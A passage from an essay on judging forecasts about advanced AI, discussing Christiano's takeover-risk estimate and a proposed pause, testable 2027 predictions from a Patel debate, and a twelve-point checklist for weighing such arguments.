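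That conclusion is enough for some decisions. Protecting models from theft and sharing evidence about risks could be worth doing even near the bottom of the range. Christiano also wants companies to pause progress in algorithms until their security is good enough, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). A pause is a far greater sacrifice, so the case for it depends more on the disputed premises and on whether competitors would pause too. Mowshowitz sensibly adds that any plan should work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

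If November 2029 passes without a takeover, that alone won't show that Christiano reasoned badly, since even a 20% risk leaves an 80% chance that it won't happen. Developers might also have slowed down because of warnings like his. The predictions for 2027 in Patel's debate can be tested sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

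### A checklist for arguments about future AI

1. **Write out every premise**, including the unstated ones. Mark each as current evidence, a forecast, a conditional claim or a possibility.
2. **Replace the vague words.** "Imminent", "rapid" and "high" need a date, a measure and a probability.
3. **Keep the conditions attached.** A coin flip "if developers go as fast as they can" isn't a coin flip.
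4. **Ask what the evidence measures.** Users' disappointment depends on the publicity as well as the model.
5. **Compare like with like.** Check how much time separates two models, and whether the tests have changed.
6. **Ask how far the evidence should move the odds.** Evidence that halves or doubles them is useful, but it proves nothing.
7. **Look for limits and shared sources.** Check compute, money and research, and count five forecasts based on one study as less than five.
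8. **Check the right record.** Being right about benchmarks doesn't make someone right about catastrophe.
9. **Trace the path to harm.** Separate the steps that people have observed from the steps that are still missing.
10. **Try ranges, then change them.** See which factor matters most and whether it still does with other reasonable numbers.
11. **Name the decision.** Find out which actions would be worthwhile at both ends of the range.
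12. **Write down what to expect within a year.** When the year is over, score the forecast, and judge the reasoning separately by what people could have known when they made it.
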